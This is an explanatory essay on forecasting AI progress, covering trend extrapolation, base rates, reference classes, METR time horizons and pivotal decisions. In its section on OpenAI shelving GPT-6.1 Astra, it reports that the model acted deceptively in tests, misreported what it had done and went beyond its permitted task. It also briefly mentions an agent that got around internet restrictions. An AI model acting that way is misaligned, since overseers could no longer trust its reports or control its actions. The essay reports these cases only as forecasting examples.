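The errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. The authors' explanation is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another. Consecutive shocks in the same direction cancel less, so the errors accumulate faster. They replaced each shock with *v*ₜ + θ*v*ₜ₋₁, where the *v*s are independent and θ sets how strongly last year's shock carries over. The variance becomes

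*K*²[(1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²).

A θ of 0.63 fits the observed errors well. The table shows its effect, again with *K* taken as known.

| Forecast horizon | Past changes | Variance without autocorrelation | Variance with θ = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 7 | 1.14*K*² | 1.12*K*² |
| 1 year | 30 | 1.03*K*² | 1.03*K*² |
| 10 years | 7 | 24.3*K*² | 42.2*K*² |
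| 10 years | 30 | 13.3*K*² | 24.1*K*² |

The correction makes no practical difference one year ahead but nearly doubles the variance ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction, the same data would give about 1%.

The correction is less secure than the overall pattern. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which fits the errors badly. The higher value may partly compensate for other faults in the model. Still, one value fits 20 forecast horizons at once, which was not guaranteed.

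Older data also helped. The errors shrank as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if each technology's drift stays the same. If drifts changed often, shorter records would have produced smaller errors because older data would be misleading.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but used the full record to drop 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster halfway through such a record could not have known which technologies to drop, so the hindcasts probably make the rule look somewhat more accurate than it is. Even among the remaining 53, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

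The technologies that improved faster also improved less regularly, with *K* equal to roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, had a drift of −0.84 and a *K* of 0.83, so its yearly changes varied about as much as their average size. AI progress is also fast, so an AI series that rises steeply can clearly be a trend and still be hard to forecast.

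A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), tested whether knowing a cause would improve forecasts. It compared the simple rule with Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a fixed proportion each time its total past production doubles. The two rules forecast about equally well across 51 products and technologies, even though Wright's law was given the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

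The tie occurs because production usually grows at a steady rate, so years and doublings of production contain nearly the same information. This supports the view that a record can be enough without an account of causes, but only while everything continues as before. If a government suddenly paid for ten times as many solar panels, Wright's law could account for the change and the simple rule could not, provided that production causes costs to fall.

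### From past cases to a probability

Events need a different calculation, because a yes/no outcome has no yearly change to project. The obvious base rate, *s* occurrences divided by *n* comparable cases, works badly when *n* is small. If none of 10 comparable companies has ever delayed a product, the obvious base rate is 0%, which Beck notes is rarely sensible.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a remedy in the eighteenth century, the rule of succession. Suppose the event has some fixed but unknown chance *p* in each case, and that before seeing any cases the forecaster considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *s* occurrences in *n* cases, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The average of *p*, weighted by plausibility, is

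(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession calculates the event's frequency after adding one imaginary case in which it happened and one in which it didn't. If the event happened in 0 of 10 cases, the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%. The imaginary cases hardly matter when there are many real ones, so 120 of 1,000 gives 12.1% instead of 12%.

Laplace's rule starts from a strong assumption. With no cases at all, it gives a probability of 1/2, which is absurd for most events. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If something has not happened for ten years, the rule gives a 33% probability that it will happen in the next ten when each decade counts as one case, 48% when each year does, and 50% when each month does. The rule is therefore most useful when the cases have natural units, such as product launches or elections.

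Beck also distinguishes base rates that describe a random draw from those that don't. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, 5% is still a fair starting point for next year, but it isn't a chance in the same sense, because a government decides whether to test and its reasons change.

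### Choosing the reference class

The choice of comparable cases often matters more than the arithmetic. In an invented example, an AI company has announced a model for next spring, and the question is whether it will miss the date. The company has announced 10 earlier models and delayed none, so the rule of succession gives 1/12, or 8%. A wider class of 40 models from all large AI companies, 12 of which were late, gives 13/42, or 31%.

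More cases wouldn't necessarily bring the two answers closer. Under Laplace's assumptions, the 90% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 24% for the narrow class and from about 20% to 43% for the wide one. These intervals reflect the uncertainty from having few cases, but not the possibility that the cases are the wrong ones to use.

The reference-class problem arises because every case belongs to many classes at once. Beck traces it to John Venn, who wrote in 1876 that two principles conflict. A narrow class resembles the case more closely, but one that is too narrow contains too few cases to give reliable statistics.

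In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency but also any other account substantive enough to guide decisions. He answers the theoretical puzzle by arguing that a probability is always relative to some condition. A delay has one probability given that this company made the model and another given that a large AI company did, and neither is the single correct one. This removes the contradiction between 8% and 31%, but a forecaster who has to give one number still has to choose a condition.

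Beck's example shows how much that choice can matter. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster estimating the chance that US inflation would exceed 5% could have used the previous 30 years, in which it never did, or the previous 73, in which it did 15 times. The rule of succession gives 3% for the shorter period and 21% for the longer one. Neither period contained many situations like a global pandemic. Inflation then surged, and Beck admits that he had stayed too close to the base rate.

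He advises staying near the base rate unless underlying conditions have changed dramatically. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that causes don't matter, since nobody can tell whether the relevant conditions have changed without some idea of which conditions are relevant.

Beck also suggests calculating the rate for several plausible classes and combining them. In the invented example, the equally weighted average is 20%. How closely the classes agree is also useful information. The two classes used for the chief-executive question gave yearly departure rates of 12% and 6%. That gap is smaller than the one between 8% and 31%, so the chief-executive question meets this criterion better.

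### Two trends in one series

The reference-class problem also affects quantities, because a forecaster has to decide how far back a trend should start. A good example is the closely watched time-horizon series from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

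In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The leading model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. The table extends that figure at both rates and at one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's plot.

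| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time horizon after one year | Time horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours | 1,470 hours |

After two years, the slowest rate gives tasks that take a person less than two working weeks, and the fastest gives tasks that take about nine months. Both fits use the same measurements, so the difference comes entirely from the starting date.

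If the drift has never changed, a forecaster should use the whole record. With seven yearly changes since 2019, the variance formula gives a one-year forecast a standard deviation of 1.07*K*, compared with 1.22*K* using only the two changes since 2024. At five years, the figures are 2.9*K* and 4.2*K*. Discarding the old data therefore increases the standard deviation only slightly at one year but much more at five, so the recent fit is more attractive for near dates if there is any good reason to think progress sped up.

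Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making this choice in January. The long trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that time, the 196-day trend would have reached 6.5 hours and the 89-day trend 9 hours.

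Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low. The measurement alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was consistent with both trends. METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In May it added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and even the slower trend's figure for a year ahead is higher than that. The old set of tasks therefore could not show which trend was right. One later score, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, is disputed.

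METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with evaluations of public models from November. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, says the updated plot includes much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

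Two reanalyses examine how reliable the record itself is. In a pseudonymous post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounts for uncertainty in METR's estimates of human working times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring about the trend but not about any question that depends on a model's exact score. Even a 10% change matters at the faster pace, since doubling times of 80 and 98 days mean growth of about 24 and 13 times a year. ErnestScribbler also notes that the true doubling time could be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

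In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, and found that length is an uneven measure of difficulty. Difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but it rises steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted partly to models with time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range may overstate how fast later models will improve. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with televisions, because the price per set doesn't reflect large improvements in quality, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same every year.

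A long record is also evidence only about what it measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's series with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but his objection is reasonable. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its time horizons don't apply to jobs in general. A forecaster therefore has a long record to use for "What time horizon will METR report next year?" but almost none for "How much of a researcher's job will AI do next year?"

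### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this way of forecasting. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which last only while certain conditions do. Astronomers can use the law of gravitation to predict when Halley's Comet will return, but a trend such as population growth doesn't support that kind of prediction, because it can stop when its conditions change. Popper thought that people who claim to foresee history treat their favourite trend as a law and can't imagine the conditions under which it would disappear.

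He also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new discoveries. AI progress looks like one of those parts.

*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay critical of long-range planning, applies the first argument to AI. Its example is the claim that, by a given year, a given sum would buy computing power equal to a human brain's if Moore's law continued. Nothing guarantees that it will continue. The essay compares this claim with the forecast of famines in the 1970s in *The Population Bomb*. The famines did not happen on the predicted scale because, according to the book's critics, the forecast left out technical and social progress. The essay rejects only extrapolation arbitrarily far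 ahead.

METR's account of its curve-fitting gives Popper some support. METR considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, but rejected it partly because the early part of the curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. Small differences in the data therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Even a long record of exponential growth can't show by itself when the growth will end.

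Farmer and Lafond's work provides the best reply. They forecast ranges of possible outcomes rather than treating trends as laws, and for solar panels they include a 5% chance that the price won't fall over 17 years. They also don't need to know what anyone will discover. Popper was right that a forecaster can't describe next decade's invention in advance, but the combined effect of many inventions on the cost of a solar panel may still be regular enough to forecast.

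How often trends break can be measured. Several of the 53 cost records contain structural breaks, points at which the trend itself changes. Farmer and Lafond did not remove them, so the hindcast errors include their effects, and they conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. If drifts changed constantly, errors would probably have grown faster than τ + τ²/*m* as the forecast horizon τ increased, but they did not over 20 years.

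That conclusion is about technologies in general, and applying it to AI raises the reference-class problem again. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and the sample excludes those without a clear improvement. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Since the group deliberately looked for jumps, its count is not a base rate, but the examples show that very large breaks happen.

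AI may be going through a smaller one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development at that company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its central estimate that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

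If the estimate is right, records from before October 2025 understate the current pace, and a forecaster has only about a year of relevant data. With one year of data (*m* = 1), the formula gives a variance of 2*K*² one year ahead and 30*K*² five years ahead. With a seven-year record and no break, the variance five years ahead is 8.6*K*².

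## Whether one decision or accident could change the answer

Under the third criterion, a question is event-like if a small change in the world would reverse its answer. The change may be an accident, such as a fire at a chip factory, or a pivotal decision, which is a single choice that would change the answer if it went the other way and all else stayed the same.

This criterion is useful because past data cannot include a decision that nobody has made yet. OpenAI's board could remove the chief executive at its next meeting, and data from earlier months might show no sign of it. A forecaster can learn from a base rate how often boards do this, but not whether this board is about to. Data-centre electricity use in 2027 depends less on any single decision, because the total would stay within a reasonable forecast interval even if a very large site were cancelled.

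### Varying the past

The test of imagining a slightly different history, which Armstrong and colleagues call a counterfactual resiliency check, is meant for forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it. When a forecast rests on causes, a critic can examine each assumed cause. When it rests on a pattern, the only stated assumption is that the pattern will continue, so the critic has to find the hidden ones. The check comes down to four steps:

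1. Write down the pattern and the prediction that someone draws from it.
2. Change something in the past that could plausibly have gone another way, given what historians and scientists know.
3. Work out whether the pattern would still have appeared, and whether the prediction would still be right.
4. If not, decide what to give up. Either the pattern is unreliable, or the belief about history is wrong, or the pattern holds only under a condition that nobody had stated.

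Hanson's model fails at the third step because the dates it relies on could easily have been different. The model treats the growth of human brains, hunting, agriculture and industry as a series of revolutions, and the next one would bring AI or artificial copies of human brains. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that climate and coal affected the dates, and that the ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution. If the Greeks had done so, forecasters would have extended a different series and reached a different date for AI, even if AI were just as hard to build.

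The model can also fail in the opposite direction. If human brains happened to be easier to scan, engineers could copy them sooner, but the dates of the earlier revolutions would stay the same.

Armstrong and colleagues think Moore's law passes this check as long as technological civilisation lasts. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or engineers had taken longer to learn to print circuits with light, other companies and methods could plausibly have filled the gap. The law may also depend on a free market. That is an example of the unstated condition in step four, so the check has worked if it reveals this dependence.

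The comparison isn't quite fair to Hanson. The proviso about civilisation excludes wars and asteroids for Moore's law, while changes in climate or geology could have altered his series. Hanson's series also covers more than a million years, which leaves far more time for things to go differently than the half-century of Moore's law. Moore's law had about 25 doublings by 2014, compared with four revolutions in Hanson's series, so the check may partly measure the length of the record, which is already the second criterion.

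Some of the imagined histories may also be less plausible than they look. People in at least seven regions invented agriculture independently within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so its timing may have depended more on climate than on luck. The Greeks had mathematicians and simple steam devices but no industrial revolution, which suggests they lacked something else it required. Armstrong and colleagues call the method new and expect others to refine it. They recommend using it to locate disagreements rather than to rule models out, and that more modest use seems right.

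### The influence of one input

The check can identify a change that would reverse an answer, but it doesn't measure how likely a reversal is. Mathematicians have a measure called influence for the simple case of Boolean functions, which turn several yes/no inputs into one yes/no result. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) credits Ben-Or and Linial with introducing influence in 1985 and recommends a textbook by O'Donnell (2021) for a full treatment.

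The definition appears in notes from O'Donnell's lectures, O'Donnell and Tan (2012), *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Let *f* be the rule, *x* a list of inputs, and *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ the same list with input *i* switched. Input *i* is pivotal for *x* if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾). Its influence is the probability that it is pivotal when every input is an independent fair coin toss:

Inf*ᵢ*(*f*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾)].

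If one person decides alone, switching that person's vote always switches the result, so that person's influence is 100% and everyone else's is zero. In a majority vote of five, a voter can change the result only when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways four people can vote, so each voter's influence is 6/16, or 37.5%. For a large odd number *n* of voters, each voter's influence is approximately √(2/(π*n*)), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate at which independent surprises average out in a total.

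A forecaster usually cares more about whether any single vote could have changed the result than about one named voter. Whenever the margin is one vote, every voter on the winning side could have changed the result.

| Voters | Influence of a named voter | Chance that some single vote could reverse the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 27.3% | 49.2% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 15.8% |
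| 1,001 | 2.5% | 5.0% |

If each director on a board of nine voted by independent coin flip, a single director could reverse about half of all decisions. Real directors discuss decisions first and often agree, so the true proportion is probably much lower.

The assumption of fair coins matters a great deal in large groups, because they are rarely close to a tie unless something keeps them there. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) describes a related measure, the Shapley value, which for ordinary voting rules is a voter's average influence over every possible lean of the voters, from certain "no" to certain "yes". In a majority vote, all *n* voters have equal power, so the average is 1/*n*. That is 20% for five voters, about half the fair-coin figure, but 1% for 101 voters, an eighth of the fair-coin figure.

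An input's influence depends on the rule for combining the inputs as well as on how many there are. Suppose four developers each have an independent 50% chance of reaching some score by June. If the question is whether at least one will reach it, one developer's result matters only when the other three fail, so its influence is 0.5³ = 12.5%. The influence is also 12.5% if the question is whether all four will reach it, because one result then matters only when the other three succeed.

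Under a parity rule, the answer is "yes" if an odd number of inputs are "yes". Switching any input reverses the answer, so every input has an influence of 100%, however many there are. But learning one input, or even all but one, leaves the forecast at 50%. High influence therefore doesn't show that one person controls the answer, or that learning one person's decision would improve the forecast.

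### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Influence is easy to calculate for an invented voting rule, but there is no formula for *f* in real history. However, some historical accidents could easily have gone the other way. In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Germany would have been the same that morning whether or not the bomb was going to kill him.

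Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, used such luck as a natural experiment, in which chance assigns the "treatment" much as a researcher would in a trial. They collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. For their main comparison, they kept only attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, and compared countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived.

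The design is persuasive because it compares countries where the leader was killed with countries where an attempt failed. Attackers tend to strike in troubled times, so a comparison with ordinary years would mix up the effects of the killing with the effects of the trouble. Both groups of countries had trouble, and once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, the leader's survival depends largely on luck.

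Jones and Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders and concluded that "small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history". A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to happen by regular means, such as elections. The effects on institutions were still visible ten years later. They found no such effect for democratic leaders.

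If killing an autocrat only ever helps democracy, the 13-point average effect means that it changes the answer to "Will this country move to democracy?" in 13% of cases. If it sometimes prevents a transition that would have happened, the proportion is higher, because opposite effects cancel in the average. For example, if it pushed 20% of countries towards democracy and 7% away, the average effect would still be 13 points, but its influence, the proportion of cases in which the answer changes, would be 27%. Either way, the estimate is compatible with most of these deaths leaving the answer unchanged. It is also imprecise, because it rests on fewer than 59 deaths.

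*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), an earlier study by the same economists, examined 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. It found that their countries' economic growth changed afterwards by more than chance would explain, and that the effect was again strongest under autocrats. Both studies fit the voting model, in which a sole decider matters more than one voter among many.

They give much less support to treating every question about autocracies as event-like. Fifty-nine assassinations in 130 years is about 0.45 a year worldwide. If there are roughly 100 leaders at a time, each has about a 0.45% chance of being killed in a given year. Multiplying that chance by 13 points gives a change of about 0.06 points in the probability of a move to democracy. A forecaster can safely ignore the possibility of an assassination until someone attempts one, but the attempt could then be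 the most important fact about the question.

### OpenAI shelves a model

No comparable set of lucky and unlucky escapes exists for AI companies, so evidence about their decisions comes mostly from single cases. One of the clearest is OpenAI's decision, announced on 28 September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back.

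On 27 September, a forecaster who knew about the October plan might have considered the question "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public by 31 October 2026?" Invented delay rates of 8% for one company and 31% for a wider class average about 20%, so the forecast would start at 80%. Recent events seemed to support it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a "breakneck" pace, in which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement.

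In the same week, OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower AI development. If warnings like these are three times as common before companies miss a release date as before they meet one, the odds of release fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or from 80% to 57%. But OpenAI says its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the training halt, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. If so, the halt may have been weaker evidence than it looked, and a forecast nearer 80% would have been reasonable.

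One announcement then removed nearly all of that probability. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date. The illustrative probabilities in the table show how a forecaster might have revised their forecasts for three differently worded questions.

| Question | 27 September | 29 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra by 31 October 2026? | 70% | 1% |
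| Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra by 30 June 2027? | 92% | 10% |
| Will OpenAI release any model more capable than GPT-6 Astra by 30 June 2027? | 95% | 90% |

The decision mattered a great deal for the first question but hardly at all for the third. As of 29 September, OpenAI hoped to reuse the model's base for future GPT-6 models, which meant much of the work could still be released under another name. A date forecast would have had a central estimate in October before the announcement, and more than half of its probability on "never" afterwards.

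The probability of a later release depends partly on whether OpenAI shelved the model, as Rai writes, or cancelled its release, as Gangwar and Moon (2026) write in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Companies sometimes return to a shelved product, so the 10% in the second row would be too low if "shelved" is the better description.

It's less clear what decided the outcome. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. If that is accurate, slightly better test results might have led to an October launch, while different decision-makers might have reached the same conclusion from the same results. A forecaster would then have learned more from a leaked test report than from a profile of the executives. But OpenAI chose that standard,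 and a company with a lower one would have released the same model.

### The trouble with imagined alternatives

OpenAI would plausibly have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if the test results had been better, but that claim comes from the company's own account of a process outsiders did not see, and nobody can test it. Every use of the resiliency check has the same problem, because two people can imagine a past event going differently, disagree about what would have followed, and have no experiment to settle it.

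Knowing the outcome makes this worse, because people often come to believe past events could not have gone differently, and even misremember their own failed predictions as correct, as Armstrong and colleagues warn. They recommend judging a prediction using only what was known when someone made it. They apply this to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance towards human-like machines in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, because the organisers were leading experts with a detailed plan and a record of solving hard problems, even though it now looks absurdly optimistic.

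Hindsight can make a forecaster underestimate or overestimate how much one decision or accident mattered, which is the third criterion. A forecaster who sees the actual outcome as inevitable will overlook decisions that nearly went the other way, while one who focuses on a dramatic turning point may exaggerate its importance and forget that the same result could have come about in other ways. For example, after 28 September the training halt looks like an obvious warning about GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI treats the two as unrelated.

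Before the outcome is known, it helps to list the decisions that might reverse it and give a probability for each branch, such as 5% for an October release if the safety staff object and 85% if they don't. Only one branch will happen, so the forecaster can't check both probabilities on a single question. Over many questions, however, the forecaster can check whether outcomes given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. This tests the forecaster's judgment about decisions in general, but it can't prove that a particular objection was decisive.

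### Pivotal but predictable

A more basic problem with the criterion is that even if a forecaster knows one person will decide the answer, that person may be easy to predict. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, because Kasparov is a much better player, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. That forecast depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it.

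Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He doesn't know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he expects to arrive. A commenter on the essay replies that this is unremarkable because any control system behaves the same way. With a thermostat set to 20°C, the room's temperature is easy to predict, but when the heating switches on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

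In these cases, later actions compensate for earlier surprises. If roadworks block one street, the driver takes another and still arrives. In chess, compensation isn't always possible, and a single terrible move could cost Kasparov the game. The result is still predictable because he very rarely makes such a move.

A decision is pivotal if the opposite choice would change the answer, and unpredictable if it is hard to know which way it will go. The table uses the voting model to separate these two properties by comparing sole deciders with groups of 101 independent voters. Its last column gives the expected Brier score of someone who forecasts the correct probability.

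| Who decides | Chance that switching a named vote reverses the result | Probability of "yes" | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, 50% likely to vote yes | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| One person, 98% likely to vote yes | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 101 voters, each 50% likely to vote yes | 8% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 101 voters, each 60% likely to vote yes | 1% | 98% | 0.02 |

The number of deciders greatly changes the second column but not the score. One reliable person is as predictable as a large group with a clear leaning, and an evenly divided group is as unpredictable as a coin. Some definitions of influence account for this predictability. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* multiplies the chance that switching an input matters by a term that depends on *p*, the input's probability of being "yes". With results coded as +1 and −1, the term is 4*p*(1 −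 *p*). It equals 1 for a fair coin but only about 0.08 for the person who votes yes 98% of the time.

A forecaster therefore needs to multiply the chance that a decision departs from what people expect by the chance that such a departure would reverse the answer. Both chances were substantial for GPT-6.1 Astra. Yudkowsky's method would have pointed towards a release, since OpenAI wanted to launch the model and was able to. But OpenAI also wanted the model to meet a safety standard, and Jain described the choice as a trade-off. Knowing someone's goals helps much less when the goals conflict and an outsider doesn't know which will prevail.

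Small risks can also add up. Suppose a launch needs ten independent approvals, from safety, legal, engineering and other teams, and each is 98% likely. Each approval looks nearly certain on its own, but the probability of getting all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

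## Thresholds and resolution rules

The fourth criterion classes a question as event-like when its answer depends on a sharp threshold. The other three criteria mainly concern the world rather than the question's wording. Under this criterion, whoever words the question strongly influences how it is classified. For instance, the answer to the question about data-centre electricity is close to even odds with a threshold of 650 TWh and nearly certain with one of 400 TWh.

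A yes/no question leaves out most of what a forecaster knows about a quantity. Someone who predicts 180 and sees 179 has made an excellent forecast, but if the question was whether the quantity would reach 180, the answer is "no". When the quantity is this close to the threshold, something that barely affects it, such as a product launch slipping by a week, can decide the answer.

A threshold of 170 is as sharp as one of 180 but may be far easier to forecast, so sharpness is the wrong criterion.

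### Distance from the forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows why. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into this single scale of general capability. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that trend continues, it will reach 180 in mid-September 2027.

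Suppose a forecaster expects 180 on that date and describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose standard deviation is 4 points. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and threshold *T*, the crossing probability is

P(reaching *T*) = Φ((μ − *T*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. For a threshold of 170, *z* is (180 − 170)/4 = 2.5, and the probability is 99.4%. For a threshold of 180, *z* is 0 and the probability is 50%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the mean should have been 179.

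| Threshold | Distance from the mean of 180 | Probability of reaching it | Probability with a mean of 179 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 2.5 standard deviations below | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 175 | 1.25 below | 89.4% | 84.1% |
| 178 | 0.5 below | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 180 | 0 | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| 182 | 0.5 above | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| 185 | 1.25 above | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| 190 | 2.5 above | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A one-point error in the mean shifts the probability by ten percentage points when the threshold is 180, but by less than one percentage point when it is 170.

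Blurring the threshold barely changes how easy or hard each question is. If a panel decides whether the index has reached "roughly 170", and its cutoff varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two variances add and the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5. The probability of a "yes" falls from 99.4% to 98.7%. For "roughly 180" it stays at 50%.

The distance between the threshold and the forecast mean matters only relative to the standard deviation. With a mean of 180, the probability of exceeding 178 is 97.7% if the standard deviation is 1 point and 59.9% if it is 8. Because the standard deviation usually shrinks as the resolution date approaches, the same question can be open two years ahead and nearly settled a month before.

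The formula has limits at both ends of the table. For 1 January 2027, Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model extends further above its central value of 169.9 (to 176.4) than below it (to 166.2), so a symmetrical bell curve probably understates the chance of a very high score. When the threshold is far away, mistakes in resolving the question matter more than the forecast. In the sample that a human expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, the AI resolvers gave the wrong yes/no answer to 2 questions in 100. At that error rate, a question with a 99.4% chance of a true "yes" would resolve "yes" only 97.4% of the time.

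### From a level to a date

Date questions contain a threshold too. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to follow the line *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years and *b* is the slope. It reaches the threshold *T* when *t* = (*T* − *a*)/*b*. If the true level is lower than the forecast by *e* throughout, the true line is *a* − *e* + *bt*, which reaches *T* at (*T* − *a* + *e*)/*b*. The crossing comes later by *e*/*b*, so

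error in the date ≈ error in the level ÷ slope.

This is exact for a straight line and approximate for anything else. An error in the level shifts the date less when the trend is steeper.

| Slope (points a year) | Effect on the date of a 3-point error in the level |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks |
| 14 | 0.21 years, or about 11 weeks |
| 8 | 0.38 years, or about 4½ months |
| 6 | 6 months |
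| 3 | 1 year |

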